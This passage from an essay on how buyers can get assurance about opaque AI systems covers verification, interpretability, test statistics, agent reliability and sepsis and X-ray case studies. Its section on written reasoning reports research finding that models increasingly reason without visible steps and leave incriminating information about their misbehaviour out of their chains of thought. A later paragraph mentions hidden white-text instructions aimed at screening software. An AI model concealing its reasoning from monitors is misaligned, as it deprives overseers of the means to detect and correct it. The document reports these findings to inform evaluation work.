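f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

In words, no change of up to ε shades per pixel can alter the answer. Even if each pixel can change by only one shade up or down, a photograph of 10,000 pixels has up to 3^10,000 variants. A proof covers all of these variants, which are too many to test one by one.

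Verification is difficult because networks are large. Many networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum *z* of their inputs and pass on max(0, *z*). A unit is off when *z* is negative and on otherwise. Once it is known which units are on, the network reduces to an easily checked linear formula. But changing the photograph can switch units on or off, and *n* undecided units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10^90. Verification tools rule out most combinations by calculating the highest and lowest values that each *z* can take. These bounds tend to become looser from layer to layer, and in a deep network they may leave most units undecided.

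Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They also showed that verification can work on a useful system by proving properties of 300-unit networks for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The tools have improved since. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. But a large language model has millions of units, and many of its operations are harder to analyse than max(0, *z*).

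Someone also has to write down the property to be proved, and faster computers would not solve that difficulty. The collision-avoidance networks take in distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can specify that a distant, slow aircraft must not trigger a sharp turn. Nobody can write a similar formula for "every photograph that contains a truck". Buyers can therefore ask for proof that small changes in brightness won't hide a truck, but not that the detector will find trucks in fog. A city can't even state mathematically that its chatbot must never mislead a tenant.

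### What interpretability research offers in 2026

Interpretability researchers try to make complex models less opaque by explaining what happens inside them. They face a problem called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. One neuron may then respond to truck wheels, window frames and the letter O, so inspecting neurons individually is confusing. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations *a* as a sum of features from a long list:

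a ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ,

where each *d* stands for a feature and nearly all the *c*s are zero for any one input. Researchers look at the inputs that make a feature active, give it a name such as "wheel", and then strengthen or suppress it to see whether the model's answer changes.

Such methods could help a buyer rule out some faults. Casper and colleagues consider a chatbot that might tell users what they want to hear, depending on their politics. A tester who can only query the chatbot can collect conversations and look for bias. A tester who also has access to the activations can train a small program to guess from them whether the user said they were conservative or liberal. If the program does no better than chance, this bias is less likely, though still possible, because the activations may contain the information in a form the program can't detect.

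*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, finds that researchers have made substantial progress in finding features and the circuits that connect them, but have largely assumed, without testing, that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. It also raises the question of whether simpler methods could detect deception or dangerous abilities just as well. Researchers also lack a standard way to evaluate their explanations, so a buyer can hardly write a contract that requires an explanation to pass an agreed test. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, supports a pilot scheme for audits of models' internal workings, with clear limits on what it could establish. A similarly limited role seems about right in purchasing. A defence ministry might use interpretability tools to investigate a failure or choose its next tests, but shouldn't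 yet accept a system because of them.

Buyers should be more careful with the explanations that come with a product. One common method fits a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to the complex model's outputs and presents the tree as the explanation. As Marijan explains, the tree is only an approximation, and critics call what it gives "ersatz understanding". The tree may agree with the system on 95 per cent of cases but differ on the unusual ones that most need explaining.

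### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Officials can read these steps without special tools. If a model recommends refusing a benefit, they can see whether the steps refer to the applicant's income or to their surname. But this works only if the text includes the considerations that produced the answer.

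That assumption is becoming less safe. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that help AISI's researchers catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One of their tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

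Mathematics problems are only a rough guide to office work, but many decisions about benefits take a trained official less than 40 minutes. A model that can do that much work without writing out its steps could probably make such a decision without recording the basis for it. An auditor who found nothing improper in the written steps would then have learned little about how the model reached its decision.

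OpenAI's research suggests the trend will continue. In March 2026, its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that training by trial and reward, and training on text from other models, can increase that control. Models that are better at predicting text to begin with also solve more problems without written steps. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour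 than earlier models' reasoning did.

Written reasoning still has some value. 凤凰网 reports that recent models became better at leaving out specified content when researchers told them to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Suspicious reasoning is therefore a good reason to investigate a system, but its absence is weak evidence that the system is safe.

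### X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

Research on chest X-rays shows what a buyer can miss when it sees only a good score. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's hospital network. They trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on other images from both and on images from Indiana.

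The network's AUC is the probability that it rates a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The network scored 0.931 on new images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The likely reason was that 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH. A model could therefore do well just by recognising the hospital. Let *a* be the share of all pneumonia images that came from Mount Sinai and *b* the share of all other images that did. A rule that rates every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image ranks a pair correctly with probability a(1 − b). It ties when both images come from the same hospital, and a tie counts as half:

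AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + ½(a − b).

Here *a* is about 0.92 and *b* is about 0.20, so the AUC is about 0.86. A rule that uses no information from the lungs therefore achieves most of the network's score.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, because these differ between hospitals. The researchers then varied the pneumonia rates in the training images for the pneumonia model. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the model scored better on images from those hospitals than when the rates were equal, but did no better in Indiana. The model had learned something about disease as well, since its score of 0.815 in Indiana is far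 better than guessing, but nobody could tell how much from its score at the first two hospitals.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021), describes a similar problem in models that detected COVID-19. The models were very accurate on images from familiar sources and much less accurate on those from new hospitals. Tools that highlight the parts of an image with the most influence on the answer often pointed to text and markers near the edges, outside the lungs.

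In these cases inspection worked reasonably well, although nobody could explain the networks as a whole. The highlighting tools needed access to the models' internals, but a buyer of the pneumonia model could have spotted the danger from a table of pneumonia rates by hospital, which would have shown 34.2% at one and 1.2% at another. A supplier can disclose such a table without revealing the model's parameters, and a hospital statistician can read it. The buyer could therefore have found this fault by overcoming secrecy and lack of skill, even though the model was still too complex to explain fully.

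### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never required this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is uncertain. Plausible theories of mechanism have also led doctors to adopt treatments that later proved useless or harmful. London concludes that careful evidence of a system's accuracy at a particular task protects patients better than a demand that someone explain it. Choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it could lead to more deaths.

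This is a serious objection to treating opacity as a reason not to buy. London's standard is also demanding. A good drug trial assigns patients at random, so a difference in recovery between the groups is probably due to the drug, even if nobody knows why it works. The X-ray scores came from comparing a model's answers with existing labels, which is much weaker evidence. A hospital could run a proper trial by randomly assigning patients to doctors with or without the model's help. London would also limit each system to the task for which it has been validated.

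But even a good trial can miss something the buyer needs to know. Suppose a hospital is comparing two pneumonia detectors, A and B. A responds to shadows in the lungs, while B responds to the word PORTABLE, which the hospital's mobile X-ray machines print in the corner of each image. Staff use these machines for patients too ill to walk, so the word appears on 90 per cent of X-rays with pneumonia and 10 per cent of those without. A also classifies about 90 per cent of each group correctly. On 1,000 X-rays, half with pneumonia, both systems get about 900 right. Testing them on more X-rays from the same hospital won't show that one is better, because they are equally accurate there. In a randomised trial, both might help doctors equally.

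The hospital then buys new mobile machines that don't print the word. A still gets about 900 right. B now calls every patient healthy, so it gets 500 right and misses all 500 cases of pneumonia. If the hospital replaces its machines gradually, and a share *q* of patients would still have the word printed when it applies, B's accuracy is 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q). Halfway through the change, when *q* is 0.5, it is 70 per cent.

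London could reply that the hospital should test again after the change, and it should, but it would first have to realise that a new X-ray machine was a reason to retest a pneumonia detector. It would realise this if it knew what B responds to. Drugs also sometimes work less well in new places, as oral rotavirus vaccines do in many poor countries. But a learned system can depend on almost anything that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data, including a hospital's printing habits, which have no effect on the chemistry of aspirin.

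So London is right that a buyer can have good evidence without an explanation, as long as the system's use resembles the trial. The third premise is also too strong. Complexity prevents buyers from approving a large model by inspection alone, but they can often learn enough to see which changes would be dangerous. If the training records showed that most of the pneumonia images came from mobile machines, a technician could cover the corner of each X-ray and run the test again without anyone at the hospital understanding B's network.

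## How much a finite number of tests can show

A buyer that can't approve a large model by inspecting it has to rely mainly on tests. The fourth premise of the argument from opacity is that tests give only partial grounds for confidence. One reason is that a buyer can run only so many trials, and a rare failure may not turn up in any of them. How much this matters depends on how rare the buyer needs failures to be, and on whether the trials are as independent as they seem.

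### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses. The buyer runs *n* independent trials, drawn at random from those uses. The chance of seeing no failure at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

After a clean run, the buyer wants to know which values of *p* it can rule out. By convention it rejects any value that would have produced a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value it can't reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

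p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the buyer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than once in 100 uses. Claiming less than one failure in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The 95 per cent describes the method rather than the particular system: a buyer that always followed this rule would accept a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit one time in twenty.

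A single failure makes the same claim more expensive. The condition becomes

e^(−np) · (1 + np) = 0.05,

which gives np ≈ 4.74, or about 47,000 trials for a limit of 1 in 10,000. The buyer should decide how many failures to allow before it starts. If it plans 30,000 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 47,000, a system right at the limit has two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

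A test that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. A system that fails once in 20,000 uses fails half as often as the limit allows, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A supplier would be sensible to refuse such a test. A fairer test would allow up to 12 failures in about 195,000 trials, and this system would pass it four times out of five.

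The benefits agency described earlier, which wanted no more than 2 per cent of claims wrongly refused at any of its 50 offices, would need to test about 150 claims per office, or 7,500 in all, and find no errors. An office with a true error rate of 1.2 per cent, which is within the limit, would have only a 16 per cent chance of getting through 150 claims without an error. The agency would have to test many more claims or accept a weaker assurance about each office.

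For many office products these numbers are manageable. A chatbot can answer 30,000 questions overnight, but checking the answers at three minutes each would take one person 1,500 hours. The complaint that tests are too few is therefore weak when the buyer can tolerate one failure in 100, but it gets stronger as the tolerable failure rate falls, because each tenfold reduction requires ten times as many tests.

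### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. If a laboratory ran 10,000 copies continuously, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Butler and Finelli thought laboratories could rarely afford the equipment to run more than ten copies.

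They also examined a shortcut in which programmers correct each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

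Testing is more practical for systems that receive inputs infrequently. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at its working speed saves no time. For a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it, Butler and Finelli calculated an expected test time of 1.32 years, compared with more than a million years for the flight computer. A program that assesses benefit claims is closer to the slower system. But Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, which is also a problem for chatbot buyers.

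In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that if software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. Testing also becomes less productive as it goes on, because common faults appear early and rare ones remain. In one command and control system, increasing testing nearly twelvefold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

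Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that this work had set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, although people often quote it that way. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much the buyer will pay. They also objected to the way standards often demand an extremely low failure rate and then accept good engineering practice as a substitute for demonstrating it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

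In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so under the zero-failure bound, showing that driverless cars are at least as safe would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars caused 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's fleet had covered 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

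Google's project became Waymo, which now has much more evidence. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March, and the company put the total at 271.3 million by the end of June. Its cars had been in 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes where the human rate predicts about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, since the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval around 3 crashes is below 9. A difference this large also takes far fewer miles to detect than the 20 per cent improvement in RAND's example.

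An outside study supports the general finding. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by American insurers, covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It estimated that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The researchers had to identify those crashes from their descriptions. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies didn't disclose their mileage.

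It is harder to establish whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo's total is just short of the 275 million miles needed, and that requirement assumes no deaths. A single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo's published comparison also counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it can't show the difference in deaths alone. Data for individual cities can also be limited. The cars had no serious crashes in either Los Angeles or Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance in Los Angeles, so the record there is strong evidence that the cars are safer. In Atlanta they would have had about 1.9, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15 per cent of the time.

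Two safety engineers disagreed about RAND's report in a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Koopman (2025) called the report dated and said mileage may mislead because every software update can undermine earlier experience, the roads keep changing, and companies have an incentive to choose a flattering human baseline. Ladkin (2025) replied that nothing in the calculations was dated. These positions are compatible, because Koopman's objections mean that a mile of driving may provide less evidence than the formula assumes, which would make the required distance longer.

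Waymo's record doesn't refute RAND's conclusion, because the company collected most of its miles while carrying paying passengers. Waymo had already decided to release the service on other evidence, and it uses these data to check that decision. Cities that license the service today can consult the record, which wasn't available to the first city. Introducing a system in stages is one way to collect such data.

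### Twenty thousand photographs from twenty flights

A test with many similar cases can provide much less evidence than one with the same number of independent cases. Suppose a defence ministry tests a truck detector on 20,000 aerial photographs, 1,000 from each of 20 flights, and finds no mistakes. If the photographs were independent, the zero-failure bound would put the failure rate below 0.015 per cent. But photographs from one flight share the weather, the camera, the terrain and often the trucks, so if the detector works on one of them, it will probably work on the next.

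Statisticians describe this with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if mistakes within a flight are unrelated and 1 if a flight's photographs all succeed or fail together. When each flight supplies *m* photographs, correlation multiplies the variance of the measured failure rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The test is then worth roughly

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent photographs. With *n* = 20,000, *m* = 1,000 and *ρ* = 0.1, the divisor is 100.9 and the test is worth about 200. Taking more photographs on the same flights would hardly help, because the value can never exceed the number of flights divided by *ρ*, which is 200 here. More flights would help a lot, even with the same total number of photographs:

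| Flights | Photographs per flight | Worth in independent photographs | Failure rate that a clean test rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | about 200 | above 1.5% |
| 200 | 100 | about 1,800 | above 0.16% |
| 2,000 | 10 | about 10,500 | above 0.03% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | above 0.015% |

The last column is approximate because the formula describes the precision of an average, not the exact chance of a clean run. A worse problem is that the ministry can't estimate *ρ* from a clean test, because the estimate depends on how mistakes cluster and there were none. The ministry has to use a value from earlier tests of similar detectors, or assume a high one to be safe.

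A supplier can therefore truthfully report "20,000 test images" and still have shown very little. A buyer should ask how many flights, hospitals or regional offices the cases came from. In the table, 200 flights with 100 photographs each give about nine times as much evidence as 20 flights with 1,000 each, though extra flights may well cost more than extra photographs.

### When someone else chooses the inputs

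The bound also assumes that the trials resemble the operating conditions, meaning the inputs, users, places and opponents the system will meet, with how often each occurs. If condition *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of use and the system fails in a fraction *pᵢ* of such cases, the overall failure rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ.

Suppose the detector misses 0.1 per cent of trucks in clear weather and 5 per cent in fog. A test with 1 per cent fog gives a failure rate of about 0.15 per cent. In a valley where one day in five is foggy, the rate is 1.1 per cent, about seven times as high. A ministry that recorded its results separately for each condition can calculate the valley's rate without new tests, by weighting each result by how often that condition occurs there. Waymo similarly weights its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

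Reweighting can't supply results for conditions that never occurred. Waymo acknowledges that none of the cities it compares gets appreciable snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. A city in Minnesota would learn little from those miles about how the cars drive in winter.

An enemy can change the weights in the formula, which makes the tested failure rate unreliable. Suppose the detector always misses trucks with a particular pattern of stripes, and no truck in 30,000 random photographs has that pattern. The ministry correctly concludes that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the enemy then discovers the weakness and paints that pattern on every truck, the failure rate becomes 100 per cent, although the detector hasn't changed. Against a well-informed enemy, the relevant number is the largest *pᵢ* that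 the enemy can bring about, and an average over random photographs gives no upper limit on it.

Civil buyers also face people who try to make their systems fail. A job applicant may hide instructions to the screening software in white text on a white page, and a fraudster may submit slightly different versions of a false claim until one succeeds. If each version has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who automates 10,000 of them has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A low failure rate per use can therefore be useless as protection against someone who can keep trying.

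Buyers usually respond by hiring specialists to attack the system. This is worth doing because one successful attack shows a weakness exists. A week without a successful attack is harder to interpret. The specialists' attempts aren't a random sample of what an enemy would try, so the ministry can't count 3,000 failed attacks as 3,000 clean trials and claim a bound of 1 in 1,000. It can report who attacked the system, what access they had and how long they spent. These details describe the effort the system withstood. They may be enough to judge whether a petty fraudster would get through, but they are much less reassuring about a hostile state.

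### The same task, eight times running

A system may also succeed at a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday. Deliberate randomness is one cause, but a slight change in the wording of a request can alter a language model's answer even with the randomness switched off. This matters especially for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, such as finding an order, checking the refund policy and making the payment. If an agent succeeds at a task 90 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds eight times running is

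0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

In τ-bench (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Shunyu Yao and colleagues gave agents the same task repeatedly and estimated how often all of a given number of attempts would succeed. On the online-shop tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, succeeded on about 61 per cent of single attempts, but it would succeed eight times out of eight on only about 25 per cent of tasks.

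That second figure is poor, but much higher than simple multiplication predicts. If every task had given the agent a 61 per cent chance, it would have managed eight successes in a row only about 2 per cent of the time. The agent must have found some tasks easy and others nearly impossible. The same average can therefore hide very different products. Imagine three agents that each succeed 90 per cent of the time overall:

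- One has a 90 per cent chance on every task. It succeeds eight times running on 43 per cent of them.
- Another always succeeds on half the tasks and has an 80 per cent chance on the rest. Its figure is 58 per cent.
- The last always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Its figure is 90 per cent.

A company could use the last agent fairly safely once it knew which tasks to keep for its staff, but it would have to check every result from the agent whose failures are spread evenly. If a supplier reports only the average success rate, the company can't tell from that which kind of agent it is buying.

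Later models succeed much more often on a single attempt, but Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues found only small improvements in reliability when they tested 14 models on two sets of tasks for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Besides average success, they measured whether agents behaved consistently between runs, coped with small changes in their instructions and surroundings, failed predictably and kept their errors within bounds. Developers have released stronger models since, so a buyer should test the product on offer rather than rely on those scores.

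Repeated runs don't replace a variety of tasks. A company that runs 100 tasks 300 times each has 30,000 trials, but runs of the same task tend to give similar results. If the correlation between those runs is 0.5, the 30,000 trials would provide about as much information as 200 independent ones. A better plan would use several thousand different tasks, each repeated perhaps eight times, with the wording varied as real customers would vary it.

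### Making do with fewer trials

Buyers usually know something about similar products, have simulators, and can concentrate on the difficult cases. Each of these can reduce the large number of real trials needed, sometimes dramatically, but each requires an assumption that the buyer has to defend.

Testing only the difficult cases can save the most trials. Suppose engineers are sure that a detector fails only in fog, and fog makes up 1 per cent of use. After 300 trials in fog without a failure, the failure rate in fog is below 1 per cent, so the overall rate is below 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or 1 in 10,000. The ministry has replaced 30,000 trials with 300. But it has assumed that the detector never fails in clear weather, and the trials in fog provide no evidence of that. Physics can justify such an assumption for a turbine disk, but nothing comparable justifies it for a learned system.

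Simulation makes trials cheaper without reducing the number required. Let *p*ₛ be the rate of failures that the simulator can reproduce and *p*ᵤ the rate of those it can't, for example because nobody programmed the glare from a wet lens. The overall rate is *p* = *p*ₛ + *p*ᵤ. A billion simulated runs without a failure can show that *p*ₛ is negligible, but they provide no evidence about *p*ᵤ. The ministry can check the simulator by running 500 scenarios both in simulation and in the field. If the results agree every time, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that they disagree in fewer than 0.6 per cent of such scenarios. That is precise enough for a limit of 1 in 100 but not for 1 in 10,000, so the number of field trials still limits what the ministry can claim.

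Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts then shifted to the test equipment and to whatever decides if an output is correct. Buyers of language models face the same problem when they use a second model to mark the answers. If the second model misses half of all failures at random, a test with no recorded failures needs twice as many trials to support the same conclusion. If it makes the same errors as the first model, it will pass those wrong answers however many trials are run.

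Prior evidence enters through Bayesian statistics, in which the buyer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it after each trial. In the simplest version of the model that Littlewood and Strigini used, the belief works like a credit of *b* clean trials that the buyer hasn't had to run. To claim a failure rate below *p* with 95 per cent probability, it needs

b + n ≥ 3/p.

If a hospital credits a new scanner program with 20,000 clean trials because an earlier version worked well, it needs only 10,000 more to claim a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The method can't establish whether 20,000 is the right credit, which depends on how closely the new program resembles the old one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of that similarity. If a supplier's last *k* products all met the requirement and the buyer knows nothing else, the chance that the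 next one will is (k + 1)/(k + 2). After five successes out of five, that is only 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

For ordinary software, there is one much more powerful kind of prior belief. A short program may contain no faults at all. Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure of this, and thinks that if there is a fault it will cause a failure at least once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 clean trials, the probability that a fault remains is

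(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.6 per cent,

if the fault causes exactly one failure in 1,000 uses, and lower if it causes more. The engineer can then be over 99 per cent confident that the program will never fail, which no number of clean trials could show by itself. Littlewood and Strigini recommended in 2011 that engineers treat good practice as evidence of this kind, for the absence of faults and not for any particular failure rate. A buyer of a truck detector can't use the argument, since everyone involved expects it to make some mistakes.

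Buying two systems and using both is another common shortcut. If each of two detectors misses 1 per cent of trucks and they fail independently, both will miss the same truck only once in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of all photographs are foggy, and each detector misses 10 per cent of trucks in fog and none in clear weather. Each still misses 1 per cent overall, but even if their mistakes in fog are unrelated, both will miss the same truck once in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). That is ten times the rate the ministry would get by multiplying the overall figures. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. The combined programs were more reliable than single ones, but much less reliable than they would have been if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for every program. Learned systems trained on similar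 photographs could easily share more weaknesses than those programs did.

Inspection, testing and the supplier's record might be sufficient together even if each is weak alone. Littlewood and Strigini considered a product that had both a successful development process and a long test without failures, and found that the combination justified more confidence than either part, but not dramatically more. They had in mind systems that are allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, where credit for a few thousand trials makes almost no difference. A hospital or a city that sets a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 needs only about 3,000 trials without a failure, and good evidence from elsewhere could reasonably replace 2,000 of them.

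## Whether a test measures the performance the buyer needs

The fourth premise of the argument from opacity is that tests give only partial grounds for confidence. A second reason for this is that a test may measure something other than the performance the buyer needs, and more trials of the same kind won't fix that. If a hospital runs 3,000 trials without a failure, the result is useful only if the trials counted the failures that matter to the hospital and included the kinds of patients it treats.

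### Construct validity and external validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and external validity if its result holds in the buyer's own setting. Suppose a bus company is hiring drivers for central London. A written exam on the rules of the road has poor construct validity, because people can know the rules and still drive badly. A driving test on country lanes does measure driving, but its external validity is doubtful, because the company's buses run in heavy traffic. A four-minute driving test in central London measures the right ability in the right place, but it is so short that it includes too few trials.

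The errors add up. Let *S* be the score a system gets on *n* test cases, and *T* the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar cases. Let *U* be its score on the same measure in the buyer's setting, and *V* its performance, on the same scale, at what the buyer actually needs. Then

S − V = (S − T) + (T − U) + (U − V).

Adding test cases shrinks only the first bracket, roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. The second bracket is the error from poor external validity and the third is the error from poor construct validity, and either can be large even when *n* is a million.

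### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. Epic Systems offered the Epic Sepsis Model as part of its patient-record software, which more than half of American hospitals and health systems use. The model reads a patient's record every 15 minutes and produces a score from 0 to 100. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis within six hours. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

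The first version, from 2018, was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and converts the sum into a probability. It was far simpler than a neural network. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic gave its AUC, the measure of ranking also used for the pneumonia network, as 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

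*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7 per cent. The researchers identified sepsis from official surveillance criteria, or from diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The AUC was 0.63 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), so sampling error could account for about 0.01 of a gap of at least 0.13.

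Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. It used billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and dated onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients. Hospitals wanted warning of sepsis their staff hadn't yet noticed, but Epic had measured how well the model predicted the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

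The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study of the sepsis model on about 77,000 patients. The model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when the researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62 per cent for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The model apparently drew on tests and treatments that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis, which would make it less useful as an early warning.

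The model also performed poorly elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 at nine other hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the median alert in two county emergency departments in Texas gave staff no advance warning.

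### Why seven alerts in eight were false

Michigan's hospitals alerted staff at a score of 6 or more. In the 2021 study this produced the following results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 843/2,552, or 33 per cent. Its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly left alone, was 29,775/35,903, or 83 per cent. That sounds respectable, but there were 14 patients without sepsis for every one who had it, so a modest rate of false alarms among them swamped the true alerts. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *π* the share of patients with sepsis, the chance that an alert is true is

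sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)] = (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 0.12.

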